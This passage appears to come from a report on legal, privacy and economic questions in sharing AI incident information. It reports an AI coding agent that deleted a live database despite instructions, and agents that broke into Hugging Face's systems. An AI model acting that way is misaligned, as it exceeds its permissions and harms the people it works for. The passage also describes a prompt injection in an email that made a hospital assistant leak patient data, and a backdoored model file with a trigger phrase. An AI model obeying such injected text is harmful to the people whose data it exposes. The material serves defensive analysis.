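| Protection | What the act provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator | People can still sue over the incident itself |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators and help one another against a threat | No price-fixing, boycotts, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Public records | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information | Covers only indicators and defensive measures |
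| Privilege | Giving information to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection | Does not mention giving it to other companies |
| Regulatory use | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | It may inform new cybersecurity rules, and other reporting duties continue |

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, the hospital's patients could not sue it for sending the warning, though they could still sue it for letting the assistant give away their appointments. The protection also covers an ISAC that receives the warning and passes it on, because the law counts nonprofits as private entities. A city may share indicators but isn't always protected, because the U.S. Code treats local governments as private entities only when they provide utility services such as water or electricity.

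The act creates no duty to respond to a warning, but it doesn't clearly protect a company that ignores one. If a bank received the insurer's alert, did nothing and then lost its customers' data in the same way, the customers might argue under ordinary negligence law that the bank had known of the danger. The act protects the bank for receiving the alert, but the customers would be suing over its failure to act on it.

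To get liability protection, a company that sends indicators to the federal government by email, web form or automated feed generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up messages about an earlier indicator and for a regulated company's messages to its own regulator about a threat. Agencies may use what they receive for defense and to investigate certain crimes, including identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

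The privilege provision covers only information given to the government. Suppose the hospital's lawyers hire an investigator whose report is privileged, meaning that the patients' lawyers can't demand it in court. Relevant parts stay privileged if the hospital gives them to the government as indicators, but if it gives the same pages to Health-ISAC, the patients' lawyers could argue that it has waived the privilege. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the protection without mentioning this limit. It is safer to write a separate technical account for other companies and leave out the lawyers' analysis.

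Contracts can make sharing legally risky, particularly for AI, because most organizations rent their models. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves existing contracts and terms of service intact. If the hospital had agreed not to disclose flaws in its vendor's assistant, the vendor could argue that sharing them breached the contract. The hospital would reply that another provision requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit over sharing an indicator. Because the two provisions support opposite outcomes, a careful lawyer would try to change the contract before relying on either.

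The antitrust exemption would cover three AI developers that exchanged examples of a prompt injection and the filters that stopped it. It probably would not cover an agreement among them to delay their next models until they had a better fix, even for good safety reasons, because that would involve their competitive plans.

### Four AI cases

The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Lawyers have to apply its general wording to events its drafters probably never considered. In the table, "settled" means that the wording leaves little doubt, not that a court has ruled on the question.

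| Case | Is it a cybersecurity threat? | Is a report about it protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs malicious code | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) |
| Prompt injection that steals data | Yes (settled) | The attack itself, yes (settled); full prompts and logs (argued) |
| Jailbreak that breaches only consumer terms | No (settled) | Only if it also exposes a security vulnerability (argued) |
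| Agent that causes harm with no attacker | Argued | Argued, with the best case for a report about a vulnerability |

**A poisoned model file.** If a file on a public site installs malicious software when someone loads it, the act covers the file's hash, the address of the server that controls the software, and a description of how it works. A file with no malicious code can be harder to classify. For example, its creator may have trained the model to write insecure software whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Planting that behavior still looks like an unauthorized effort to damage the integrity of other people's systems, so the act probably also covers the phrase and a description of its effect.

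**A prompt injection that steals data.** The hidden line in the hospital's email was an unauthorized effort to obtain confidential information, so it was a threat. The line and the address that received the list are indicators. One item in the definition covers tricking "a user with legitimate access." Congress presumably wrote it with phishing in mind, and lawyers could argue over whether an AI assistant is a user. The hospital doesn't have to settle that question, because the same facts also fit another item, which covers ways to defeat a security control.

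Legal protection for the rest of the hospital's record is less certain. Other hospitals want the complete system prompt, the assistant's permissions and a log of its actions so that they can repeat the attack, but the act protects only information that is necessary to describe the threat or vulnerability. The assistant's permission to email strangers without approval seems necessary, since the attack depended on it, but 40 pages of instructions about appointment types don't. Cutting the prompt to the shortest version with which the attack still works would keep the record useful for testing and make its protection clearer.

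Suppose a subscriber persuades a chatbot to write an explicit story, which violates only its consumer terms of service. The jailbreak is not a cybersecurity threat under the act, because the definition excludes actions that breach only consumer terms. If the developer wants to warn its competitors about the prompt, it could argue that the prompt reveals a security vulnerability, which the act defines separately and without that exclusion.

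That argument depends on which safeguard the jailbreak defeats. The act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from revealing other customers' conversations fits this definition, but training that discourages explicit stories does not, because such stories harm no computer system. The same problem arises with a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a dangerous biological virus, although the danger is far greater. The developer has a stronger case if the jailbreak produces software for breaking into banks' systems, because this may lead to an attack on one of them.

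The exclusion mentions only consumer terms, so it would not automatically apply to a company that broke a business contract with the developer. The developer would still have to show a threat to a computer system or the information on it. Much of what AI developers want to tell one another about dangerous capabilities may therefore fall outside CISA 2015, and they would have to rely on their own agreements and general antitrust law when sharing it.

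An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. A coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database that it had access to, despite instructions not to change anything. A company reporting such an event could argue that the deletion was unauthorized, that it damaged the integrity and availability of information, and that the definition doesn't require a human culprit. An opponent would reply that an "effort to adversely impact" a system implies a purpose, which a malfunctioning program doesn't have.

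The company has a better argument if it focuses on the vulnerability, which can be a flaw in a "process, or procedure" as well as in software, even if nobody has attacked it. A report that the agent's credentials let it bypass a freeze on changes could qualify, but an account of how the agent misunderstood its task would be less likely to.

Even then, the antitrust exemption would be less certain than the liability shield. The exemption applies only when companies exchange information to help deal with a cybersecurity threat, whereas the shield covers any qualifying indicator shared for a cybersecurity purpose, which includes protection against vulnerabilities. A company could argue that the exemption applies because an attacker might exploit the same flaw later. That argument would be convincing if the flaw were excessive permissions, but not if an agent had given customers wrong information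 about their insurance.

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is an easier case, at least for the victim. Someone else's software entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so the company could describe the intrusion as a threat regardless of what the agents' developer intended.

### Lapses and extensions

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It lapsed the next day, when the federal government shut down, and Congress has since extended it for short periods.

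| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | The act lapsed | None |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it in the bill that reopened the government | January 30, 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapsed again for a few days | None |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a longer extension | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it in another temporary funding bill | December 11, 2026 |

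The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the extension did not change the definitions or the conditions for protection. The extension therefore did not clarify the AI cases.

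Because the act is extended through funding bills, its survival depends on unrelated disputes. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the latest extension 90 to 6 in August, but the House had already approved a bill with a different end date. Long-term renewal faces a further obstacle because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

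Supporters have therefore turned to the annual defense bill. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to extend the protections through 2035, DiMolfetta reported on November 2 in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House version contains that extension. It would also define AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). That could help companies whose AI tools detect attacks or write warnings. From MeriTalk's description, it's less clear whether the bill would protect reports about jailbreaks or malfunctioning agents, since defining AI doesn't by itself change the definition of a threat.

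A Senate vote to begin debating its version of the bill failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November. With control of both chambers about to change after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

In early December 2026, CISA 2015 was still in force and due to expire on December 11. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that Congress was negotiating another temporary funding bill, which would last until late March, but that the outcome was uncertain. The article doesn't mention the act, but the last few funding deals extended it, so this one may too.

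### What stays lawful without the act

If the act expires, companies may still share threat information. Banks were sharing it through FS-ISAC 16 years before Congress passed the act, and the act does not restrict otherwise lawful disclosures. The hospital could still tell other hospitals about the hidden line, its contracts would still bind the recipients, and TLP would work as before. Anything a company shared while the act was in force would keep its protection.

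Without the act, the company's lawyers would have to check each disclosure against privacy, communications and antitrust law, and they could no longer count on a quick dismissal if somebody sued. Some older safeguards would remain, but they wouldn't replace the whole act. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their statement doesn't stop a private company from bringing an antitrust lawsuit. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure information keeps some voluntary submissions to DHS out of public records.

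It is unclear how much sharing would stop if the act lapsed again. The Congressional Research Service warns that exchanges between companies, and even the market for cybersecurity services, "may collapse" without the act's explicit authorizations. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that the lapse in late 2025 appears to have had a limited effect on sharing. The article gives no figures, and the lapse lasted only six weeks, during which companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the act. The effect could be greater if companies did not expect the act to be renewed soon.

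A lapse might harm new programs most because their participants have no established habit of sharing. Industry associations warned House leaders in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, which relies on the act's protections. The associations were lobbying for renewal, so they had reason to stress the danger.

### Meetings with the government

Companies have also lost some protection when they share information in discussions with officials. From 2006, DHS held many of these discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings and publish their records. DHS exempted CIPAC from that law, so a power company could describe a weakness without competitors or reporters present.

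DHS closed CIPAC in March 2025. Its successor council, ANCHOR-CI, lacks CIPAC's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC. Companies that take part might therefore share less or send a lawyer along with their engineers.

CISA 2015 fills only part of this gap. If an engineer at an ANCHOR-CI meeting describes a malicious prompt, the description can qualify as an indicator. But the act's rules for sending information to DHS cover email, web forms and automated feeds, and they don't specify how its liability protection applies to spoken information. Meetings also cover subjects that aren't indicators, such as how several utilities would cope if an AI model they all used stopped working.

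### European rules

Two European Union laws also support voluntary sharing. Article 29 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for essential and important organizations, requires member states to let these organizations exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, techniques and near misses. Article 45 of DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of financial companies, lets them exchange threat information within trusted communities. Both laws call for sharing arrangements that protect sensitive information, and organizations must tell their regulator when they join one.

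Neither article grants anything like CISA 2015's immunity from lawsuits or its antitrust exemption. DORA instead requires participants to respect business confidentiality, data protection law and guidelines on competition. A European bank therefore has clear permission to share, without an expiry date like the one in the American law, but it has to make sure each exchange complies with those rules.

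The European laws deal better with two problems that AI raises. NIS2 allows exchanges to include suppliers where relevant, and DORA lets an exchange set terms for involving technology providers, so its members can decide in advance when to tell an AI vendor. EU law also defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt computer systems or harm their users, which doesn't require an attacker. A European company whose coding agent had deleted a database would therefore have a stronger claim that the law permits it to warn others, though less protection if a customer sued over the warning.

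## Removing identities from incident reports

If a hospital can't count on the law to protect it, it can still ask the exchange to hide who it is. The exchange has to consider three kinds of identity when it edits the hospital's report:

- the hospital itself
- the people in the data, who include the 212 patients and any staff who signed emails
- the scheduling product and the model inside it

The patients, hospital and vendor involved in an incident have different interests. The patients' identities need complete protection, and other defenders don't need their names. The hospital may be happy to name the product it blames, while the vendor would rather it didn't. Other customers badly need to know which product was involved, but if few hospitals use it, naming it helps readers guess which hospital was attacked.

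MITRE's exchange promises data that is "appropriately sanitized," in the words of Colter and colleagues, who don't describe the method. An exchange would sensibly begin with the edits that cost defenders least:

1. Delete names. The exchange removes the hospital's name, the patients' names and the staff's email addresses. (US law already requires senders to remove some of this.) Defenders lose almost nothing.
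2. Make details less exact. "212 patients" becomes "100 to 500 patients," and "May 12" becomes "spring." Defenders may no longer be able to tell which version of the model was running.
3. Delay the report. After six months, fewer people will connect it with a news story or a letter to patients. But in the earlier example, the attacker tried the bank three weeks after the insurer, so a long delay would have made that warning useless.
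4. Combine cases. The exchange reports only that six healthcare providers lost data through assistants that could email strangers. Readers learn which permission to restrict, but they don't get the hidden line or the order of events, so they can't repeat the attack.

Deleting every name can make a long log impossible to follow. The exchange could instead replace each person's name with one label, such as Patient 17, throughout the log. However, a reader could then collect everything in the log about Patient 17, and a rare illness and an appointment time might be enough for a neighbor to recognize them.

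### k-anonymity and the hospital's record

Details like these are called quasi-identifiers. None identifies anyone alone, but a few together often do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

k-anonymity is a way to measure this risk. A table of records is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. For a single incident report, the closest equivalent is the number of organizations that fit the description. If k organizations fit and the reader knows nothing else, the chance of guessing the right one is 1/k.

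Suppose there are 6,000 hospitals. Forty use the scheduling product, and three of those have an integration that lets the product answer a shared mailbox. The figures in this table are invented, and each row adds a detail to the row above.

| The report reveals | Hospitals that fit | Chance of guessing | What defenders lose without this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is a hospital | 6,000 | 1 in 6,000 | Hospitals can't tell that the attack was on a system like theirs |
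| It uses this product | 40 | 1 in 40 | The other 39 customers don't learn that they may be exposed |
| It has this integration | 3 | 1 in 3 | Customers can't tell whether their own setup is open to the attack |

Naming the product makes a correct guess at the hospital 150 times more likely, and describing the integration makes it about 13 times more likely again. If the exchange wanted at least ten hospitals to fit every report, it would have to remove one of these details. Removing the product's name is probably better for most readers. If 200 hospitals let some assistant answer a shared mailbox, the chance of guessing correctly falls to 1 in 200, and all 200 learn which connection to check. The exchange could then ask the vendor to warn its own customers, although the vendor could probably work out from its records which of the three hospitals was involved.

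Even 1 in 3 may be too optimistic. Each of the other two hospitals with the integration knows that it wasn't the victim, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly. If a local newspaper reports that a hospital has written to 212 patients, anyone who sees that number in the exchange's report can identify the hospital. All three hospitals may come under suspicion even if nobody identifies the victim.

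### How AI makes re-identification cheaper

An investigator used to need hours to match a report against newspapers, job advertisements and vendors' announcements, which gave some protection to organizations that nobody was very interested in identifying. AI agents can now do this search with little human effort.

In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and had an AI agent search the web for it. The agent found the right publication for six of them, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist. The quasi-identifiers were descriptions of research projects, which a redactor could hardly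 remove without making the interviews pointless. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was a courtesy rather than a safeguard.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, wrote a profile of each from their posts, and removed names, handles and links. An agent identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had not been trying to hide, so the agent would probably do worse against someone who was.

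Neither experiment tested the attack on organizations, but hospitals leave comparable traces. A vendor may announce that a hospital has bought its product, and the hospital may advertise for someone to maintain the integration. An exchange should try the attack on its own edited reports before releasing them, since it already knows which organization each report describes and the test costs a few dollars.

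### Recognizing the model

In reports about AI systems, a model's output can also identify the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The researchers then changed the text to see how much of this ability survived.

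| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words put in random order | 88.9% |
| Another model paraphrased them | 91.4% |
| Another model summarized them | 58.1% |

For each change, the classifier was trained on text altered the same way, which a determined reader could also do. Paraphrasing a transcript therefore protects identities only weakly. Summarizing it works better, but a reader's guesses are still nearly three times as accurate as chance, and an engineer can't reproduce an attack from a summary.

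Deleting the text and keeping only the agent's actions may not be enough either. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they browsed websites. For the most recognizable model, their classifier scored 96% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Timing was the strongest clue. Random delays between actions confused the classifier, but retraining it on delayed recordings largely restored its performance. An incident log contains similar information, so an exchange might remove exact times and keep only the order of events.

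These methods work much less well outside their training conditions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the same models through different agent software, accuracy fell almost to chance, although training on both kinds of software restored much of it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested an older identification method on two newer models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The method relies on answers to eight standard questions, which were too unstable to tell the two versions apart. Technical details, such as the model's settings and how it splits text into tokens, were more reliable.

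A classifier can also attribute text to the wrong company. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If a reader used such a classifier on an anonymous report about a dangerous failure, OpenAI might have to deny an incident that had nothing to do with it.

The Frontier Model Forum has six members. A member that receives an anonymous report from another can rule itself out, so it has at least a 1 in 5 chance of guessing the sender before reading the report, and it may not need a classifier to identify the sender.

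### Recognizing the organization from a transcript

Two hospitals using the same model may have assistants that behave differently, because each has its own system prompt. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a program to decide whether two conversations came from the same assistant. They tested it on 50 conversations from each of five airlines' public assistants, after replacing the airlines' names, changing the destinations and flight details, and cutting the opening turn.

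The program's AUC was 0.867, meaning it had an 86.7% chance of rating a random pair from the same assistant as more alike than a random pair from different assistants. Guessing would score 0.5. With 50 conversations from each assistant, the AUC rose to 0.927.

This matters for the hospital because anyone can write to its assistant. Suppose a reader has narrowed the victim to the 40 hospitals with the product, writes to all 40, and compares the replies with the transcript in the report. In a harder test, where the assistants differed only in their system prompts, one setting of White and colleagues' program identified 36.7% of true matches and wrongly matched 9.5% of the others. At those rates, the reader's list of matches would contain about four wrong hospitals and have a 37% chance of including the right one. The list could help someone who already suspected a particular hospital, but it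 wouldn't be proof. Telling apart 40 hospitals that use one vendor's product may also be harder than telling apart five airlines.

A system prompt is sensitive even with the company's name removed, because competitors could use the information in it without knowing whose it was. A hospital's prompt might list which doctors see private patients, and an insurer's might reveal when the company settles a claim without argument. The sender should cut the valuable lines from the prompt before submitting the report, because only its own staff know which lines those are.

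### What aviation does

Aviation has the best-known system for handling confidential reports. In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that the airline discussed only internally. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the following May, but it recognized that its power to punish pilots for breaking its rules would discourage them from reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

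A report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) arrives with the sender's name on a detachable strip. Two analysts read it within five working days and can send out an alert if the danger is urgent. They may phone the sender with questions. Once they have what they need, they return the strip to the sender as proof of filing, remove all identifying information, and destroy the original. The edited report can then go into a public database. An AI exchange could do the same, so that a break-in to its database would expose fewer identities.

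In return for reporting, the sender gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

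The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. It had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. When the total was 1.4 million, NASA wrote that the program had never revealed a reporter's identity. This is NASA's own claim, but a serious breach would probably have become public, and pilots have kept reporting.

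ASRS hides the identity of the person who reports a hazard but can name its location. In 2023 it warned Los Angeles International Airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X." Naming the airport didn't reveal who had reported the problem because so many pilots use it. The hospital would like the exchange to name the scheduling product in the same way, but the product has only 40 customers, so naming it could help others identify the hospital.

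ASIAS, the other aviation program that MITRE cites as a model, collects data from whole companies. The FAA chose MITRE to hold the airlines' data. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2017), MITRE gathers the data and removes information that identifies the operator before combining it. In 2019, the participants included 47 airlines and 88 business operators (NBAA, 2019).

ASIAS used the combined data to analyze the warnings that cockpit systems give when a plane flies too close to the ground, and in 2009 an industry safety team adopted three new measures based on that work. Since 2010, airlines have also been able to compare their own safety figures with an anonymous average, according to ASIAS. An airline can learn that it has an unusual number of ground warnings without finding out which airlines have fewer.

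### What AI lacks

MITRE could be the independent recipient for AI incident reports, since it already runs an exchange and doesn't regulate anyone. But AI has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to suspend a pilot's license, which is very valuable because pilots can't work without one. Companies generally don't need a license to run an AI agent, and they worry mainly about lawsuits and lost customers, which no regulator can promise to spare them.

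A pilot can describe a mistake from memory without asking the airline, but an engineer who reports that an AI agent deleted a database needs the prompts and logs to explain why it did so, and these belong to the employer.

AI incident reports are also harder to anonymize because there are fewer of them. One report among 106,087 in a year is hard to trace, but Kumar and colleagues found only 487 public events involving agents and other autonomous systems in more than four years. ASIAS can protect identities with a few dozen airlines because it keeps the raw data private and gives participants combined results. That approach would suit the 40 hospitals better than the six largest developers, who could learn a lot about one another from an average of six numbers.

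A ground warning means much the same thing on every airliner, so ASIAS can add up warnings from different airlines. AI exchanges still lack common fields for recording what an agent did.

### Calculating totals without collecting the reports

ASIAS depends on trusting MITRE with the original data. A trusted third party can itself suffer a breach, as the MIT team that presented a system called SCRAM in 2020 points out in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. SCRAM lets companies calculate joint statistics without showing their figures to anybody.

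SCRAM uses multi-party computation, and a simpler version shows the principle. Suppose three hospitals lost $40,000, $70,000 and $20,000 to attacks on their AI assistants and want to know the total. Each hospital splits its loss into three random pieces that add up to that loss, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The invented figures below are in thousands of dollars.

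| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 15 | −30 | 55 | 40 |
| B's loss | 100 | 20 | −50 | 70 |
| C's loss | −5 | 60 | −35 | 20 |
| Announced sum | 110 | 50 | −30 | 130 |

The three announced sums add up to 130, the correct total. Hospital B can't learn anything about A's loss from the −30 it received from A, because A chose that piece at random.

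Each company encrypts its figures before sending them, and SCRAM computes the result without decrypting them. All the companies then help decrypt only the result, according to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. In the test, seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents. The results suggested that some areas of security deserved more attention, including firewalls and similar defenses at the edge of the network, and keeping an inventory of hardware so that only authorized devices get access.

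The test included only seven large companies, which can't represent everyone, and it concerned ordinary cyberattacks rather than AI. But the same method could answer a useful question about AI, such as how much money companies have lost through agents that could send email without approval. It couldn't pass on the hidden line from the hospital's email, reveal a new kind of attack that nobody had thought to ask about, or verify that a company entered its losses honestly. Exchanges would still need individual reports for those purposes.

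### Differential privacy and small numbers

A correct total can reveal one organization's loss even when the encryption works. If the three hospitals publish a total loss of $130,000, and the total rises to $190,000 after a fourth joins, anyone who compares the two totals can tell that the fourth lost $60,000.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answer. It requires that, for any result the exchange might publish,

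probability with the incident included ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The exchange chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, including any one incident can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.65, so a reader learns little about whether that incident is in the data.

For a simple count, the exchange can meet this requirement by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise stays within about 6 of zero 95% of the time. If 600 incidents involved prompt injection, the published figure would usually fall between 594 and 606, which is accurate enough for practical purposes. If only six did, the figure would usually fall between 0 and 12, and readers couldn't tell whether there had been a dozen incidents or none.

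Protecting a whole company takes more noise than protecting a single incident, because one company may have reported many. Suppose seven companies contribute 50 incidents, as in the SCRAM test, and any one company may contribute up to 20. The noise has to be 20 times larger, so the published total could easily be wrong by 100. Each further question answered weakens the privacy protection, so the exchange has to add more noise or stop answering.

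Today's AI exchanges appear to be small, so they would probably do better to publish a broad range, such as "fewer than ten," and wait for more reports before breaking the figures down by product or sector. A range does not mathematically guarantee anonymity, and a newcomer could still reveal itself by raising the count from nine to ten, which would change the published range.

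## Why organizations share or hold back

Most reporting of AI incidents is voluntary, so an exchange that waits for more reports before breaking down its figures may wait a long time. The hospital's managers have to decide whether it is worth telling anyone about the hidden line, when the hospital would bear nearly all the burden of reporting it and other organizations would get most of the benefits.

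### What a report costs and what it brings

| Cost | What could happen to the hospital | What could reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Its analyst spends days writing up the attack and answering questions | Short forms, and software that fills them in from logs |
| Lawsuits | Patients' lawyers try to obtain the report | Legal protection |
| Regulators | An official reads the report and opens an investigation | A recipient with no power to punish |
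| Reputation | Patients hear of the attack and go elsewhere | Removing names |
| Help to rivals | A competitor copies the hospital's new filter for nothing | Requiring members to contribute too |
| Leaks | Somebody steals the report from the exchange | Destroying the original after editing |

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) cites two studies in which companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. A confidential report should do less damage if it stays confidential. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003 in which confidentiality may have been broken. In one, a software company cut ties with CERT, a federally funded reporting center, after accusing it of passing vulnerability details to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker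 intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

A company can also profit from withholding information. If it knows how to stop an attack, it might keep the method to itself, hoping the attack will hit a competitor and drive away that competitor's customers.

In return for reporting, the hospital may get technical help, a fix from its vendor, and some credit with partners for being open. But the largest benefit of an exchange is usually other members' warnings, and the hospital will receive those even if it reports nothing, unless the exchange limits them to members who contribute.

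### The free-rider problem

Suppose two insurers, A and B, each have one AI incident a year. Reporting an incident costs the sender c = 2 and is worth b = 5 to the recipient. In each cell below, A's gain comes first and B's second.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever organization B does, organization A is better off by 2 if it stays silent than if it reports, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had reported. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever the sender loses something by reporting but the recipient gains more than the sender loses.

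The insurers may do better if they deal with each other every year. Suppose each reports until the other hides an incident, and then stops for good. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an insurer puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. If both keep reporting, A's gains are worth

(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w)

If A stays silent this year, it gains b now and nothing afterward. Reporting is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to

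w ≥ c/b

With c = 2 and b = 5, w has to be at least 0.4 for A to keep reporting. At w = 0.5, continued reporting is worth 6 to A, compared with 5 for silence, so A reports. At w = 0.3, continued reporting is worth only about 4.3, so A stays silent.

The weight an organization gives to the future benefits of sharing depends on its patience and on the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. A startup that may run out of money by then has little reason to protect its standing in an exchange.

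A sharing arrangement that works well for minor incidents can fail when a serious one occurs. At w = 0.5, A's future gains from the arrangement are worth 3 today. A would report an incident to keep those gains if reporting meant a loss of 2, but would hide it if the loss were 4. An exchange might therefore circulate routine warnings for years without hearing about the incident its members most need to know about.

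The threat to stop reporting also works only if B finds out that A hid an incident. If B has a 50% chance of finding out, A's expected loss from hiding it is 1.5, less than the 2 it saves. B's chance would probably be lower for an AI near miss, which may leave no trace outside A's own logs.

Adding members makes the exchange more valuable. In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, each firm gains the same amount from every other firm that reports. With six members, the number in the Frontier Model Forum, each would lose 2 by reporting and gain 25 from the others' reports. If all the others stopped reporting to punish one silent member, w would need to be only 2/25, or 0.08, for reporting to be worthwhile.

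This probably makes large exchanges look too easy to sustain. Five companies might not want to give up one another's reports to punish the sixth. A threat to expel the sixth would be more believable, since the others would lose no reports they were still getting. Reports also overlap. Naghizadeh and Liu recognize this in another example, where each additional member adds less than the one before. If four companies report the same jailbreak, the last three reports may do little more than confirm the first.

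### When sharing changes what firms spend

Companies may hold back information even if a report costs nothing to write. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that choose how much to spend on security. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

In the simplest version, each dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose two hospitals would each spend $100,000 alone:

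| What they share | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each shares half of what it learns | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only B shares half | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both hospitals are equally secure in every row. Mutual sharing saves each a third of its budget, but A can save even more if it stops sharing while B continues. B then pays for all its own security, and A benefits from half of that larger budget. B gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without additional incentives, neither firm will share.

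If somebody enforces sharing, both firms' total expected costs fall, but the firms don't always become more secure because they may cut their own security spending too much. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information reduces its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. Its total expected cost still falls because the savings exceed the increase in expected breach losses.

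In the model, a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other. The researchers knew this was unrealistic, but they wanted to show that sharing can fail even when neither firm gains from the other's breach. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Most ISACs were very new then, so the second figure may be low partly because they reached few companies.

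### When customers reward sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion because their model includes customers. Two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk of a damaging leak. But its sharing also reassures the other firm's customers, so the other firm can raise its price, which allows the first firm to raise its own.

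Under these assumptions, firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when customers can easily switch between their products, because price competition then reduces their profits most. Larger firms also share more, since they have more sales to gain from. Sharing by one firm encourages the other to share.

These results depend on customers finding the practice reassuring. If it instead reduces demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares anything.

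### When somebody can check

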